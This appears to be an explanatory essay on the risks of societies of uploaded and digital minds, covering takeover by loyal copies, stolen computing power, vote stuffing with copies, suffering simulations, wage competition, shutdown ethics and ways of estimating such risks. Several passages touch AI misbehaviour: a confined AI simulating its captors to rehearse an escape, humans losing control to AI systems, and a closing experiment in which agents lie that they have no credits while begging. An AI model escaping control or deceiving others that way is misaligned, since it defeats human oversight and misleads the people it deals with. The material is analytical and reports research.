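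Hanson's reply is a good one to the claim that market competition leads to one superorganism. Finnveden and colleagues support part of it by observing that humans' goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person may come into conflict because each wants its own happiness. The reply is less reassuring about a group that already controls the host, because such a group does not have to be efficient. Identical copies may invent very little and still be able to guard a computer room. Hanson himself says that strong central rulers are more feasible among uploads than among us, since a ruler can run faster than everyone else and fill sensitive posts with copies.

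He also thinks that low wages would remove most of the profit from slavery. If a free worker costs little more than the hardware she runs on, an owner gains little by not paying her. But this is only a reason not to enslave uploads, whereas Bostrom and Shulman's conqueror wants the hardware. A conqueror who already has loyal copies to run on it may have no use for the previous inhabitants.

### Who can steal computing power?

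The 1,000 loyal copies need as much hardware as 100,000 residents, so the threat they pose depends on whether they have to pay for it. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger of brain emulation depends heavily on the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Brain emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

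Someone who steals computers in a world of uploads can fill them with copies at once, whereas a thief who steals a factory today still has to hire workers. The copies can then help to steal more computers. Where computers are secure, an ambitious upload has to earn or borrow the money for every extra copy, which takes time and attracts attention.

Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing emulation technology would make it safer if people can keep their computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and free software because of some arguments that computers can be secured. Security is a matter of degree, though. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that much of the expected damage from attacks may come from rare, very large ones, because many machines share the same weakness. A society might suffer only minor thefts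 for decades and wrongly conclude that its hosts were safe.

Eckersley and Sandberg also argue that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while processors are still slow enough to make its effects more gradual. They suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. A larger first population should make it harder for one upload to get far ahead of the rest.

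### What could prevent a takeover

If a society runs on many hosts with different owners, no single owner controls everyone. By Vrousalis's definition, each extra independent supplier makes an upload less vulnerable, because she can get her computation elsewhere. But to move, she has to have her old host send a copy of her to the new one, and she can't easily check that the old owner has deleted the original. Separate hosts also protect people much less if all the hosts run the same software, as with accidental deletion. Hanson expects most uploads to crowd into a few dense cities, which could also leave them dependent on a few power and cooling systems.

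Uploads would be much safer if they owned the machines they run on. A hostile electricity supplier could still easily pause them, but would find it much harder to read, copy or edit them. Most people may be unable to afford a machine if Shulman and Hanson are right about wages, since someone who can only just pay the rent can't save up to buy one. A founding charter could give each person enough hardware to run slowly, which would be very cheap if cost is proportional to speed.

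Legal rights could protect poorer uploads too, but someone has to enforce the law inside the host, and elections are easy to win if voters can be copied easily. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg on "ballot box stuffing" with copies. Suppose a party has 400,000 supporters out of a million voters. It needs just over 200,000 loyal copies to win a majority. If the copies run at a thousandth of ordinary speed, they need about as much computing power as 200 normal residents. The party would then have the legal right to run the host without having broken any rule.

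Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies must either regulate the creation of such minds or give up one person, one vote. Hanson thinks that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. Under that system, the slow copies would have about 200 votes between them, but anyone who could afford to run faster would have more votes than their neighbours.

Rival powers may be a better safeguard than any constitution, because they can intervene from outside. Biological people might still control the electricity, or another uploaded society might refuse to trade with a tyrant. This works while the powers are roughly equal. If economies double every month, a state with a six-month lead has an economy 64 times as large as its rival's. Rivals could also make matters worse, because a government that fears being overtaken may lift its limits on copying. Bostrom and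 Shulman also point out that a group of selfless copies spread across several countries could survive the actions of any one government.

These obstacles make it fairly unlikely that one upload could suddenly take over a well-designed society with many hosts. They give much less protection to a society that rents a single host from one company. Its members would depend on the company's goodwill from the first day, and could lose it without doing anything wrong.

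### How long could the regime last?

Most tyrannies end, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that the causes that brought down past governments might have little effect on a regime of digital minds. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Human leaders die and their successors want different things, but digital minds need not age. This difference may matter less than it seems, because an analysis by Sandberg found that the average dictator would have stayed in power only about four years longer without ageing. New technologies such as the printing press have spread rival beliefs, but an invention is unlikely to help a powerless group defeat a regime that is already dominant. Soldiers have joined rebellions, but AI systems that fully shared the regime's goals would not.

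Over a long enough period, the regime's own values might change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could preserve its founding goals in a stored mind and start a fresh copy whenever a difficult case arose. Several copies could hear the facts in different orders and compare their verdicts. Officials who had to remember more could work under supervisors who had been reset more recently. A regime that still feared change could stop technological progress altogether or ban philosophical enquiry. A ban on enquiry would keep the regime stable even if its values made no sense on reflection.

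Such control could develop in stages, with a ruler first securing a few decades of stability and then using that time to arrange a few centuries more. Finnveden and colleagues also observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is about 63% after 1,000 years and over 99% after 5,000. But the chance might fall as people improve their safeguards. If it halved every century, the total probability would never exceed about 18%. A permanent state could also be a good one, such as a lasting guarantee of basic rights.

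Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could be made stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate. They think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years if it met no aliens, and would give at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. These estimates are about what is possible for a regime that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and arm. The ruler of one uploaded society among many would first have to defeat the other societies or win their consent.

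Even a dominant regime could end if it met a stronger alien civilisation, ran out of usable energy or suffered a universe-wide physical catastrophe. Finnveden and colleagues say they also cannot rule out its members' goals drifting in a way that no test detected. A regime inside a simulation that doesn't control the computer running it is also vulnerable because people outside can turn the computer off, even if the regime has perfectly loyal police and a founder who never dies.

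## Could a simulated civilisation survive and still be a catastrophe?

A society of uploads could escape deletion, shutdown and takeover and still be a catastrophe if its members were miserable enough. A host that ran a million suffering minds at a thousand times ordinary speed would produce a billion years of suffering in one calendar year. The opposite failure is a society in which nobody suffers because nobody is conscious.

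### Six kinds of terrible simulation

Saad describes six kinds of simulation that could contain catastrophic amounts of suffering, if some simulated minds can suffer. A laboratory, a games company or a private owner could run most of them on its own computers, without a takeover happening first.

Research may need very large numbers of subjects who suffer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a century like ours leads to nuclear war, and simulates it many times with slightly different starting conditions. If the true figure is 5%, an estimate from 100 runs will typically be wrong by about two percentage points, and one from 10,000 runs by about 0.2. But the more accurate study will contain about 500 nuclear wars. If each run has eight billion conscious people, those wars will affect four trillion people in total. Saad suggests that researchers could use subjects who are not conscious,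 though they would need some way to be sure of that.

Players of games like *StarCraft II* and *Civilization* already send simulated people into battle, and dozens die in a typical round. Today's characters are presumably not conscious. Future players might want more realistic characters, and those characters might feel what happens to them, perhaps without the players knowing.

Simulated victims could also make threats more credible. A blackmailer could show he was serious by starting to carry out the threat on copies of people his target cares about. He would need only a computer and a stolen copy. An employer could send unproductive workers to a dreadful simulation as a warning to the rest. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warns that pirates who steal a single copy of an upload might torture millions of copies into working as slaves.

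A superintelligence might run conscious simulations as part of its work, which would be mindcrime on a huge scale. It might simulate history to predict people better, or try out its plans on model societies. An AI system confined to a virtual environment might simulate its captors to rehearse an escape. Saad thinks this could happen even if its designers gave it the values of someone who was virtuous except for not caring about suffering in subprocesses. The system might also mistake pain for pleasure. As a precedent, Saad mentions that a flipped sign caused OpenAI to accidentally train a language model to express negative sentiment while its developers were asleep. A superintelligence could do all this without taking over a society, but after a takeover it would have more computers and nobody to stop it.

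Some owners of digital minds might create suffering for its own sake. A cruel person today can have only so many children, and human bodies limit how much pain each victim can feel. An owner of digital minds might be able to exceed both limits, and Saad sees no reason to think that the worst human pain is close to the worst possible. A torturer who feared interference could hide the victims on a small private computer. Only someone who had first gained overwhelming power could torture them openly on a large scale.

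### A lawyer for a dollar an hour

Saad's remaining kind of catastrophe could result from ordinary competition, without a cruel owner or a programming error. Employers want productive workers, and Saad sees no reason why the most productive state of mind should be happy; it might be extreme, anxious concentration.

Competition between copies would leave workers little power to refuse such conditions. Hanson gives the example of an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is willing to be copied if the copy would find its life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware, and the copy starts work at once and repays the loan from its wages. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so the wage keeps falling as long as any capable lawyer will accept copying at the current rate. Even if most uploads refuse, they will lose their jobs to copies of those who agree, and a large share of all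 lawyers could end up being copies of one upload.

Gizmodo quotes Hanson on where wages would settle. A worker would earn the cost of renting and running her hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Let *r* be the hourly cost of the hardware, *T* the cost of training one upload, *n* the number of copies made after training, *h* the hours that each copy works, and *m* the extra hourly pay. The hourly wage is then

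*w* = *r* + *T* / (*n·h*) + *m*.

Suppose the hardware costs $1 an hour, training a lawyer costs $100,000, and each copy works for 10,000 hours. If *m* is zero, a single lawyer must charge $11 an hour to cover her costs. With 1,000 copies, training adds only a cent an hour, and each can charge $1.01. While lawyers still earn $50 an hour, every new copy makes nearly $49 an hour above its costs, so lenders have a strong reason to pay for more.

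A biological lawyer could not live on $1.01 an hour. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers whether AI in general could push wages below what people need to live on, although average wages have risen through two centuries of automation. Hanson notes that biological people could still grow richer if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads. If computers were scarce, rents and wages would both be higher, but the extra money would go to the computers' owners.

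The formula also shows what would happen to free time. An upload who is awake but not working still has to pay for her hardware, so if she works *s* hours out of every 24, her wage for each hour of work has to cover 24/*s* hours of running. With the same $1 hardware, and ignoring training, she needs the following wage.

| Paid hours in every 24 | Lowest hourly wage that covers her costs |
|---|---|
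| 8 | $3.00 |
| 12 | $2.00 |
| 16 | $1.50 |
| 24 | $1.00 |

If the market wage is $1.50, a lawyer who wants an eight-hour day earns $12 and owes $24. She could run more slowly in the evenings to save money, but she would experience less of them. Uploads would still rest where resting raised their earnings enough to cover its cost. For example, a lawyer who did twice as much work per hour when rested could work eight hours and compete with someone who worked 16. Hanson expects uploads to lose only the "frills" that do not add proportionally to long-term productivity. No human can work 24 hours a day for long, so the last row fits only temporary copies like those in Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which could start rested and end after one short task.

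Any of this could happen without anyone seizing power, but a government strong enough to limit copying might prevent it. Bostrom and Shulman think that even a basic income would soon require such limits, because the number of claimants could otherwise grow almost without end. The limits might have to apply nearly everywhere. In one of Saad's scenarios, some countries ban virtual labour for ethical reasons or to protect human jobs, but investment moves to countries that allow it, and opposition gradually fades.

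### Would the lawyer's life be worth living?

Hanson thinks such lives could be good. Econlib (2016) quotes him pointing out that almost all humans lived on near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago, and that a billion still do. Few people would say that none of those lives were worth living. In some respects an upload would be better off than a medieval peasant. She need never be hungry, and if computing is cheap, her surroundings could be as beautiful as she likes, though the main thing she would lack is time to enjoy them.

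Hanson also relies on the uploads' own choices. If a woman agrees to be copied many times, he infers that she prefers many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

That argument is weak, because employers would choose workers who accept low pay, whether or not they are happy. Suppose one lawyer enjoys her work and would accept $1.10 an hour, while another hates it but would accept $1.05 because she is terrified of not existing. Employers would copy the second lawyer. Hanson himself expects the dominant values to be those of the few uploads with the most extreme values, and expects lenders to look for people whose values are "extreme and pliable". Econlib predicts that most uploads would be copies of "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Bostrom and Shulman hold that consent is not enough, since someone could engineer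 it, or one unusually compliant person could copy herself into a vast exploited underclass. They also think we should try not to make minds whose lives will probably be wretched, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

However, competition could also favour cheerful people. Someone who loves hard work needs no extra pay to do it, so *m* is lower for her. The outcome depends on whether contentment or fear is the cheaper way to get good work from an upload, and nobody has evidence on this. Hanson is right that low wages alone would not prove that uploads were miserable, but uploads could agree to work and still be unhappy.

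A small mistake about this could be very serious because the populations involved are so large. Suppose we could measure how good a life is, with zero for a life that is neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Ten billion people with lives worth 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Ten trillion uploads with lives worth 1 each have a total of ten trillion, so anyone who simply adds up welfare should prefer the uploads. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, because it seems wrong to prefer a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. But if the average upload's life is worth −1 instead of 1, the total is −10 trillion, a catastrophe ten times as large as the total good in the ten billion people's lives.

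### Could competition remove enjoyment, or consciousness?

While uploads remain close copies of human brains, they can still enjoy things when they have time, but that might change once people can redesign minds. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) argues that fierce competition between editable minds would remove everything that isn't directly productive, including love, family, art and hobbies. It also quotes Bostrom's worry, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that consciousness might disappear too. The result would be a technologically advanced society with no one in it to benefit, which Bostrom calls "A Disneyland with no children".

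Competition could remove consciousness from a simulated civilisation without anyone wanting that outcome. Suppose that the processes responsible for consciousness use 5% of an upload's computation, and an engineer finds a way to do the same work without them. The edited minds cost 95 cents an hour to run instead of a dollar. If wages barely cover running costs, unedited minds can no longer compete.

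The example assumes that an engineer can remove consciousness and keep useful thought. If consciousness is what certain kinds of useful thinking feel like, a more efficient mind without it may be impossible. Enjoyment looks easier to lose. A mind probably needs something to steer it towards its goals, but that need not feel pleasant overall.

The blog Bayesian Investor (2017) expresses no fear of this outcome and places it in a distant future in which no single power dominates. The timing is plausible if Hanson is right that people will be able to copy brains long before they can usefully reorganise them. But a simulated society that runs a thousand times faster than the outside world could reach its distant future within a few of our years.

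In a Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander sees one faint hope. If economic activity became complex and regular enough, it might work like a new kind of physics, in which patterns could reproduce, evolve and eventually think, just as life emerged from chemistry. He warns that this half of the post is "total crackpottery".

### Why nobody might notice

If substrate independence is false, no one in a society of uploads would ever be conscious. Saad writes that a galactic civilisation of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction. It would still look like a thriving civilisation to a visitor, who could see its cities grow, read its novels and hear its citizens say they were happy.

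The citizens' reports of feelings would prove little because, as Hanson notes, an upload must act as if it had feelings whether or not it has them. Inspecting the host wouldn't settle the question either, because an inspector who could follow every step of the computation would still need a correct theory of consciousness to know which steps mattered.

If competition later eliminated consciousness, behaviour might change too. Citizens might stop talking about their feelings because doing so gave them no competitive advantage. But outsiders could reasonably think they were just busy, and workers in some jobs might keep talking about their feelings because customers liked it.

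Saad hopes that research will show which digital systems are conscious, but accepts that it may fail or come too late. In the meantime, he suggests building both biological and digital paradises, so that at least one has conscious inhabitants. He thinks this mixture might have the highest expected value, but a simple calculation counts against this. Suppose there is a 50% chance that digital minds are conscious, and that if they are, resources produce 100 times as much value when spent on them as on biological people. If spending everything on biological people is worth 1, spending everything on digital minds has an expected value of 50, and an even split has 25.5. The split is better only if additional resources add less and less value, or if we care especially about avoiding a 50% chance of a future without conscious beings. That second concern seems reasonable when everyone might be lost.

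### Could ending a world be the lesser evil?

Saad considers whether shutting down our world, if it is simulated, could be better than letting it continue. His reasoning also applies to an uploaded society, which someone outside may be able to shut down.

Every society eventually ends, and its last generation has its lives and projects cut short. Saad argues that, from an impartial point of view, it is no worse for this to happen to us than to people who live later. Whether shutdown is bad then depends on whether the remaining time would be good or bad. If the future holds mostly misery, shutdown could be an "escape hatch".

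On some moral views, shutdown could be better even if the future contains more happiness than suffering. Let *G* be the total happiness still to come, *B* the total suffering, and *k* the weight that someone gives to suffering compared with an equal amount of happiness. Ending the society is then better if

*k·B* > *G*.

If there will be ten times as much happiness as suffering, someone who weighs the two equally should let the society continue, but someone who gives suffering 20 times the weight should not. Some people hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, so for them *k*, the weight given to suffering, is in effect infinite.

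Saad also describes a view on which each additional good adds less value than the one before, while each additional harm counts in full. If we are simulated, the world outside probably contains a great deal of good, so our happiness adds little value while our suffering still counts in full. If we are not simulated, an attempt to trigger a shutdown fails, and Saad thinks little is lost. But the attempt would take effort that could have gone into relieving suffering directly. The view also makes the value of a happy life here depend on how many happy people live in places we can never reach, which is hard to believe. One motive for the view is to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but some philosophers doubt that a moral theory has to avoid it.

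People who care more about the good the future could contain have a strong reply to the claim that every society ends anyway. If a society of a billion people with 80-year lives ends a million years early, 12.5 trillion people never live. Saad thinks that much of the future's potential value may lie in virtual paradises, whose inhabitants could have more and better experiences than any human, and shutdown would destroy that potential.

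A terrible society might also recover. Suppose that its people will suffer for 1,000 years, after which the society either recovers and has a million good years or has a million more bad ones. If the good years are as good as the bad ones are bad, and we weigh the two equally, letting it continue is better only if recovery is at least slightly more likely than not. Someone who gives suffering more weight would require a higher chance. Two people with the same moral views could therefore disagree about shutdown because one of them expects reform. It is more reasonable to expect reform if the misery comes from low wages than if it comes from a ruler with permanent control of the host.

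Even if shutdown looks like the best option, Saad warns against choosing it too soon. If a ship is leaking slowly and will probably sink, staying aboard for a while may still be wise, because someone might fix the leak or find a lifeboat. Waiting is much less attractive when the passengers are in agony. If a committee takes a month to decide whether to shut down a society that runs a thousand times faster than real time, the inhabitants suffer for another 82 years.

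The operator of an uploaded society can avoid this choice by pausing it. The suffering stops at once, and the record survives while people decide whether to repair the society, restart it or delete it. Inhabitants of a simulation who try to provoke their simulator may not have this option. A pause also requires someone with access to the host who wants the suffering to end, and an owner who profits from the suffering or enjoys it will not. The risk that such a person might later get the record is a reason to delete it.

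Saad's other warning concerns people who act alone. If many well-meaning people can each end a world, it takes only one who wrongly believes that ending it is for the best. Let *e* be the probability that any one of them makes this mistake, and *n* the number of people. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one makes it is

1 − (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *e* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 63%. If the switch worked only when five particular people agreed, and each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of a mistaken shutdown would be one in ten billion. Five copies of the same upload would be a poor choice, because they would probably all make the same mistake.

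## How can a probability be put on events that nobody has observed?

Nobody has watched a society of simulated minds end, so nobody can estimate its risks by counting past cases, as insurers do for house fires. Writers have tried four other methods: counting the observers who might be in our position, multiplying a chain of conditional estimates, asking experts, and running small societies of AI agents to see how many collapse.

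### Counting simulations

Turchin and colleagues want to know which type of simulation we are in, if we are in one. They assume that the probability of being in a given type is proportional to the number of times anyone runs it. If *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number of runs of type *i* and *n* is the number of all runs, the probability is

*n<sub>i</sub>* / *n*.

Turchin and colleagues expect the types of simulation that need the least computing power to be the most numerous. Similarly, most people have seen nuclear explosions only on film, because showing a film costs far less than setting off a bomb. Simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time might take over 10<sup>80</sup> operations a second. One human mind needs at most about 10<sup>20</sup>, so the same computer could run at least 10<sup>60</sup> minds instead. A simulation still needs enough computing power to support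 consciousness and let us do what we ordinarily do. The researchers conclude that ours most likely uses little computing power, is centred on a single observer and is set near the arrival of self-improving AI.

Their own guesses show that this method is fragile, because the answer depends almost entirely on whichever guess is largest. If simulators need about 1,000 runs to confine newly built AI systems and a trillion to deter hostile ones, the deterrence runs make up all but a billionth of the total. If deterrence took only 1,000 runs, the deterrence runs would make up half.

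It also depends on how we treat our uncertainty about that guess. Suppose there is a 1% chance that anybody runs the trillion deterrence simulations, and a 99% chance that only the other 1,000 runs exist. If we weight these possibilities by their probabilities alone, we have a 1% chance of being in a deterrence simulation, because that is the chance that any exist. If we also weight each possibility by how many observers it contains, the chance rises to 99.99999%, because the expected number of deterrence runs is ten billion, ten million times the number of other runs. Philosophers disagree about which answer is right, and whether the doomsday argument works depends on the same question.

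Turchin and colleagues also discuss whether every run should count equally. An engineer could in principle slice a computer into two thinner ones that each run the same mind on half the electricity. If each half counted as a full observer, slicing computers would change the odds of being simulated. They therefore consider weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses. If a simulated mind uses a millionth of a brain's energy, but there are a billion simulated minds for every brain, they still outweigh the brains by 1,000 to one. But under this rule, a simulator with a fixed supply of energy gets the same total weight from a billion low-energy runs as from one high-energy run, so we should expect to be in the type of simulation that simulators spend the most energy on.

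### The doomsday argument

Turchin and colleagues base their forecast of an early end on how long our simulation has lasted, whereas a better-known version of the doomsday argument uses the number of people who have lived. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* credits this better-known version to Brandon Carter and John Leslie.

About 100 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank, or place in the order of all human births, is about 100 billion. Suppose there are only two possibilities, which seem equally likely before you consider your rank. Either 200 billion people will ever live, or 200 trillion will. If you are equally likely to be any of them, the probability of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The first probability is greater by a factor of

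(1 / 200 billion) / (1 / 200 trillion) = 1,000.

Bayes' theorem multiplies the original odds by this factor. Even odds become 1,000 to one, so the smaller total is now about 99.9% likely. At about 130 million births a year, the remaining 100 billion people would all be born within 800 years.

Starting with more optimism doesn't change the result much. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* gives an example in which the initial probability of early doom is only 5%, yet early doom still ends up close to certain. With the totals used here, 5% becomes 98%. To end with roughly even odds, someone would have to start out 99.9% sure of the larger total.

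The argument depends on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, known as your reference class. There is no agreed rule for choosing this group. When Turchin and colleagues ask whether someone's position in history is suspiciously special, they leave out 17th-century peasants, who could not have considered the simulation hypothesis. If we likewise count only people who have heard of the doomsday argument, and there have been ten million so far, the argument implies only that there will probably not be vastly more, which could be true because people lose interest in it.

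A common reply is that the argument leaves out the evidence of your own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply, because more observers means more chances for you to be one of them. In the example, this multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Your birth rank then divides them by 1,000, which returns them to even. The two effects cancel for any pair of totals, because your existence multiplies the weight of a hypothesis with *N* people by *N* and your rank divides it by *N*. You are left with whatever you believed on ordinary evidence.

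The self-indication assumption also has strange results. It implies that if one cosmological theory predicted a trillion times as many observers as its rival, we should be almost certain of it before making any astronomical observations. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) notes that Bostrom, who named the assumption, did not accept it as a general principle. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković found several arguments for it flawed or inconclusive, so he thinks opponents of the doomsday argument need a different reply.

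The self-indication assumption also supports the 99.99999% answer about deterrence simulations, whereas the self-sampling assumption supports the 1% answer. Anyone who uses self-indication to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion should therefore be almost certain of being in any type of simulation that has even a small chance of being enormously common. Many people who like using self-indication against the doomsday argument would probably not accept this.

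### Doomsday inside a simulation

Birth rank is weaker evidence in a simulation, because the simulator could have started history at any date. If the run began in 1900, most of the 100 billion people before us never lived in it. Turchin and colleagues therefore apply the argument from birth rank only to how long a single simulation lasts. They add that a false past would make an early end more likely, since a world that began yesterday will probably end tomorrow. But they doubt that our world is so new, because someone would have had to compute our memories first, although many short runs could reuse one set of memories.

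Replies to Carter and Leslie's version of the doomsday argument, which is based on birth rank, don't necessarily work against the version based on duration, which the physicist Richard Gott proposed and Turchin and colleagues use. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* discusses a rule called full non-indexical conditioning. Under this rule, we judge a hypothesis by how likely it is, if the hypothesis is true, that someone with exactly our memories and experiences exists. The rule cancels the argument from birth rank, but it is unclear whether it cancels the one from duration. The statistician Radford Neal rejects Gott's argument on the simpler ground that nobody has justified the assumption that our moment is a typical one.

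The reply from one's own existence can also fail if simulators have limited computing power. Suppose a simulator can run 200 trillion lives, either in one long history or in 1,000 short ones of 200 billion lives each. The number of observers is the same, so your existence is not evidence for either. But the long history contains one person with your birth rank, while the short ones contain 1,000. The odds shift to 1,000 to one in favour of a short history, even on the assumption that was supposed to cancel the shift. This is the strongest case for an early end that can be made by counting observers. But we still have to estimate whether simulators prefer many short histories to one long one, and include that estimate in the original odds.

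People in an uploaded society would at least know when it began, but they would have to choose which clock to measure its age by. Suppose it ran at ordinary speed for nine years and a thousand times faster for the tenth. By the host's clock it has lasted ten years, so Gott's argument gives an even chance that it will end within another ten. By the inhabitants' clock it has lasted 1,009 years, so the argument gives an even chance that it will end within another 1,009, which would take about one year of host time at its present speed. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either clock.

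### Multiplying conditional estimates

Another way to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event is to divide it into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. In 2023 Saad gave estimates of this kind for simulations with conscious inhabitants. He gives about a 60% chance that large ones become feasible within a century, provided that technological progress does not halt. If they do, he gives about a 40% chance that people run thousands or more of them without believing the inhabitants are conscious, and about a 60% chance that people run that many intentionally. He gives a 25% chance that nobody runs that many.

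These three figures add up to 125% because unwitting and intentional use could both happen. A 25% chance of no wide use leaves a 75% chance of some wide use. The chances of unwitting and intentional use add up to 100%, so they must overlap by 25 percentage points. Multiplying each figure by the 60% chance of feasibility gives the overall figures.

| Outcome | If conscious simulations become feasible | Overall |
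|---|---|---|
| Wide use, all of it unwitting | 15% | 9% |
| Wide use of both kinds | 25% | 15% |
| Wide use, all of it intentional | 35% | 21% |
| No wide use | 25% | 15% |
| Not feasible within the century | – | 40% |

The chance of wide use is therefore 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%, and the chance of wide unwitting use is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. Both figures assume that progress continues. If there is a 20% chance that a catastrophe or strict regulation stops it, they fall to 36% and about 19%.

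Saad also divides up the 25% chance that feasible simulations are not widely used. About 15 points, or three-fifths of the total, are for another disaster, in which humans lose control to AI systems that choose not to run such simulations. About 5 points are for a universal ban, which leaves about 5 for other reasons.

An estimate split into steps is much easier to argue about than a single overall guess, because a reader who disagrees with one step can replace that figure and keep the rest. For example, someone who thinks conscious software has only a 10% chance of becoming feasible would get 7.5% for wide use and 4% for unwitting use.

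But changing one figure may require changing others. Suppose that in half the cases where conscious simulations become feasible, ordinary AI training can produce a conscious mind, and that in the other half only brain emulation can. The chance of unwitting use might be 70% in the first case, since nobody would have set out to make a mind, and 10% in the second, which averages to Saad's 40%. If scientists then showed that only emulation worked, we should lower the 40% to 10% and also lower the 60% chance of feasibility. A reader who lowered only the chance of feasibility would still overestimate unwitting use.

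The method's main weakness is that small errors multiply. Five steps with an 80% chance each give 33%, but five steps at 60% give only 8%. Saad's two-step chain stops at the creation of the simulations. Estimating the chance of a failure would take several more steps, such as an operator deleting unrecognised minds and nobody having kept a copy. A long chain also describes only one route to failure. The flood planner that models villagers is not a large social simulation in Saad's sense, so his estimates would leave out the villagers it harms.

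### Asking experts

One person's estimates may be eccentric, so another approach is to ask many people. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) report their survey of 67 people from February and March 2025. They defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience. They asked participants to count only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, and to ignore any made by aliens or by simulators of our universe. Participants gave probabilities and explained their reasons.

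The median participant gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will create one. The median chance that one will exist was 4.5% for 2025, 20% for 2030, 40% for 2040, 50% for 2050 and 65% for 2100. Many participants lowered their estimates because a catastrophe might come first. The 65% is therefore not directly comparable with Saad's 60%, which assumes that progress continues and is about whole simulated societies, not a single mind.

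Caviola and Saad also asked participants to predict the median answer of their own professional group for 2040.

| Group | People | Median chance by 2040 | Average prediction of that median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 35% | 33.2% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 15% | 30.4% |
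| No specific expertise | 4 | 31.5% | 32% |

The AI experts thought their colleagues were much more sceptical than they were themselves. Caviola and Saad suggest that people may hesitate to say openly that they expect digital minds soon, or that the survey may have attracted people with that expectation.

The overall median also depends on who took part. If the survey had included 18 forecasters and seven digital minds researchers, the median would probably have been lower. Forecasters arguably deserve more weight because they regularly find out in their work when they are wrong, or less because they know less about consciousness. Only seven forecasters took part, so their median could easily have been different.

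Caviola and Saad recruited through digital minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and say they probably over-represented people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recommend also reading a larger 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, which had a more representative sample of AI researchers. In that survey, the median estimate of the year by which there is a 50% chance of AI systems with subjective experience was 2050, both among the researchers and among members of the US public. Caviola and Saad's survey also produced a figure of 50% by 2050, so selection may not have distorted that figure much, although the two surveys asked slightly different questions.

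The survey is less useful for judging failures. Participants who assumed that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040 expected digital minds to have the combined welfare capacity of a billion humans within another five years. They disagreed about whether people would create the minds deliberately or as a by-product. They also disagreed about whether the minds' welfare would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good, so the survey gives no usable probability for a society that survives in misery.

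The main weakness of such surveys is that participants may never find out who was right. Forecasts about AI abilities can be checked against test results. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, AI models would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The starting figure on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result for a new model that people could compare with these predictions. No such test exists for subjective experience. If the first digital mind appeared in 2030, someone who had given it a 5% chance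 and someone who had given it an 80% chance might still be arguing in 2040 about whether it had happened.

### Running small societies

Experiments with artificial societies produce outcomes that researchers can count. Saad imagines rerunning the 21st century thousands of times to see how often it ends in nuclear war. Nobody can do that yet, but researchers now put language models into small simulated worlds and observe what happens.

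*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulated a town with more than 40 places. It ran five versions of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents had memories, diaries and over 120 possible actions, from sending messages to arson. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote, and they died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. All five versions had the same rules, roles and resources, and only the language models differed.

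| Model running the agents | Survivors out of ten | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Medium |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, within four days | Extreme |

Violence was a poor predictor of survival. The Gemini agents committed crimes steadily for 15 days and all lived, while the GPT-5-mini agents did little harm and died because they failed to coordinate. Agents that survived were not necessarily honest. The Claude agents committed no thefts, assaults or arson, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which one of them begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

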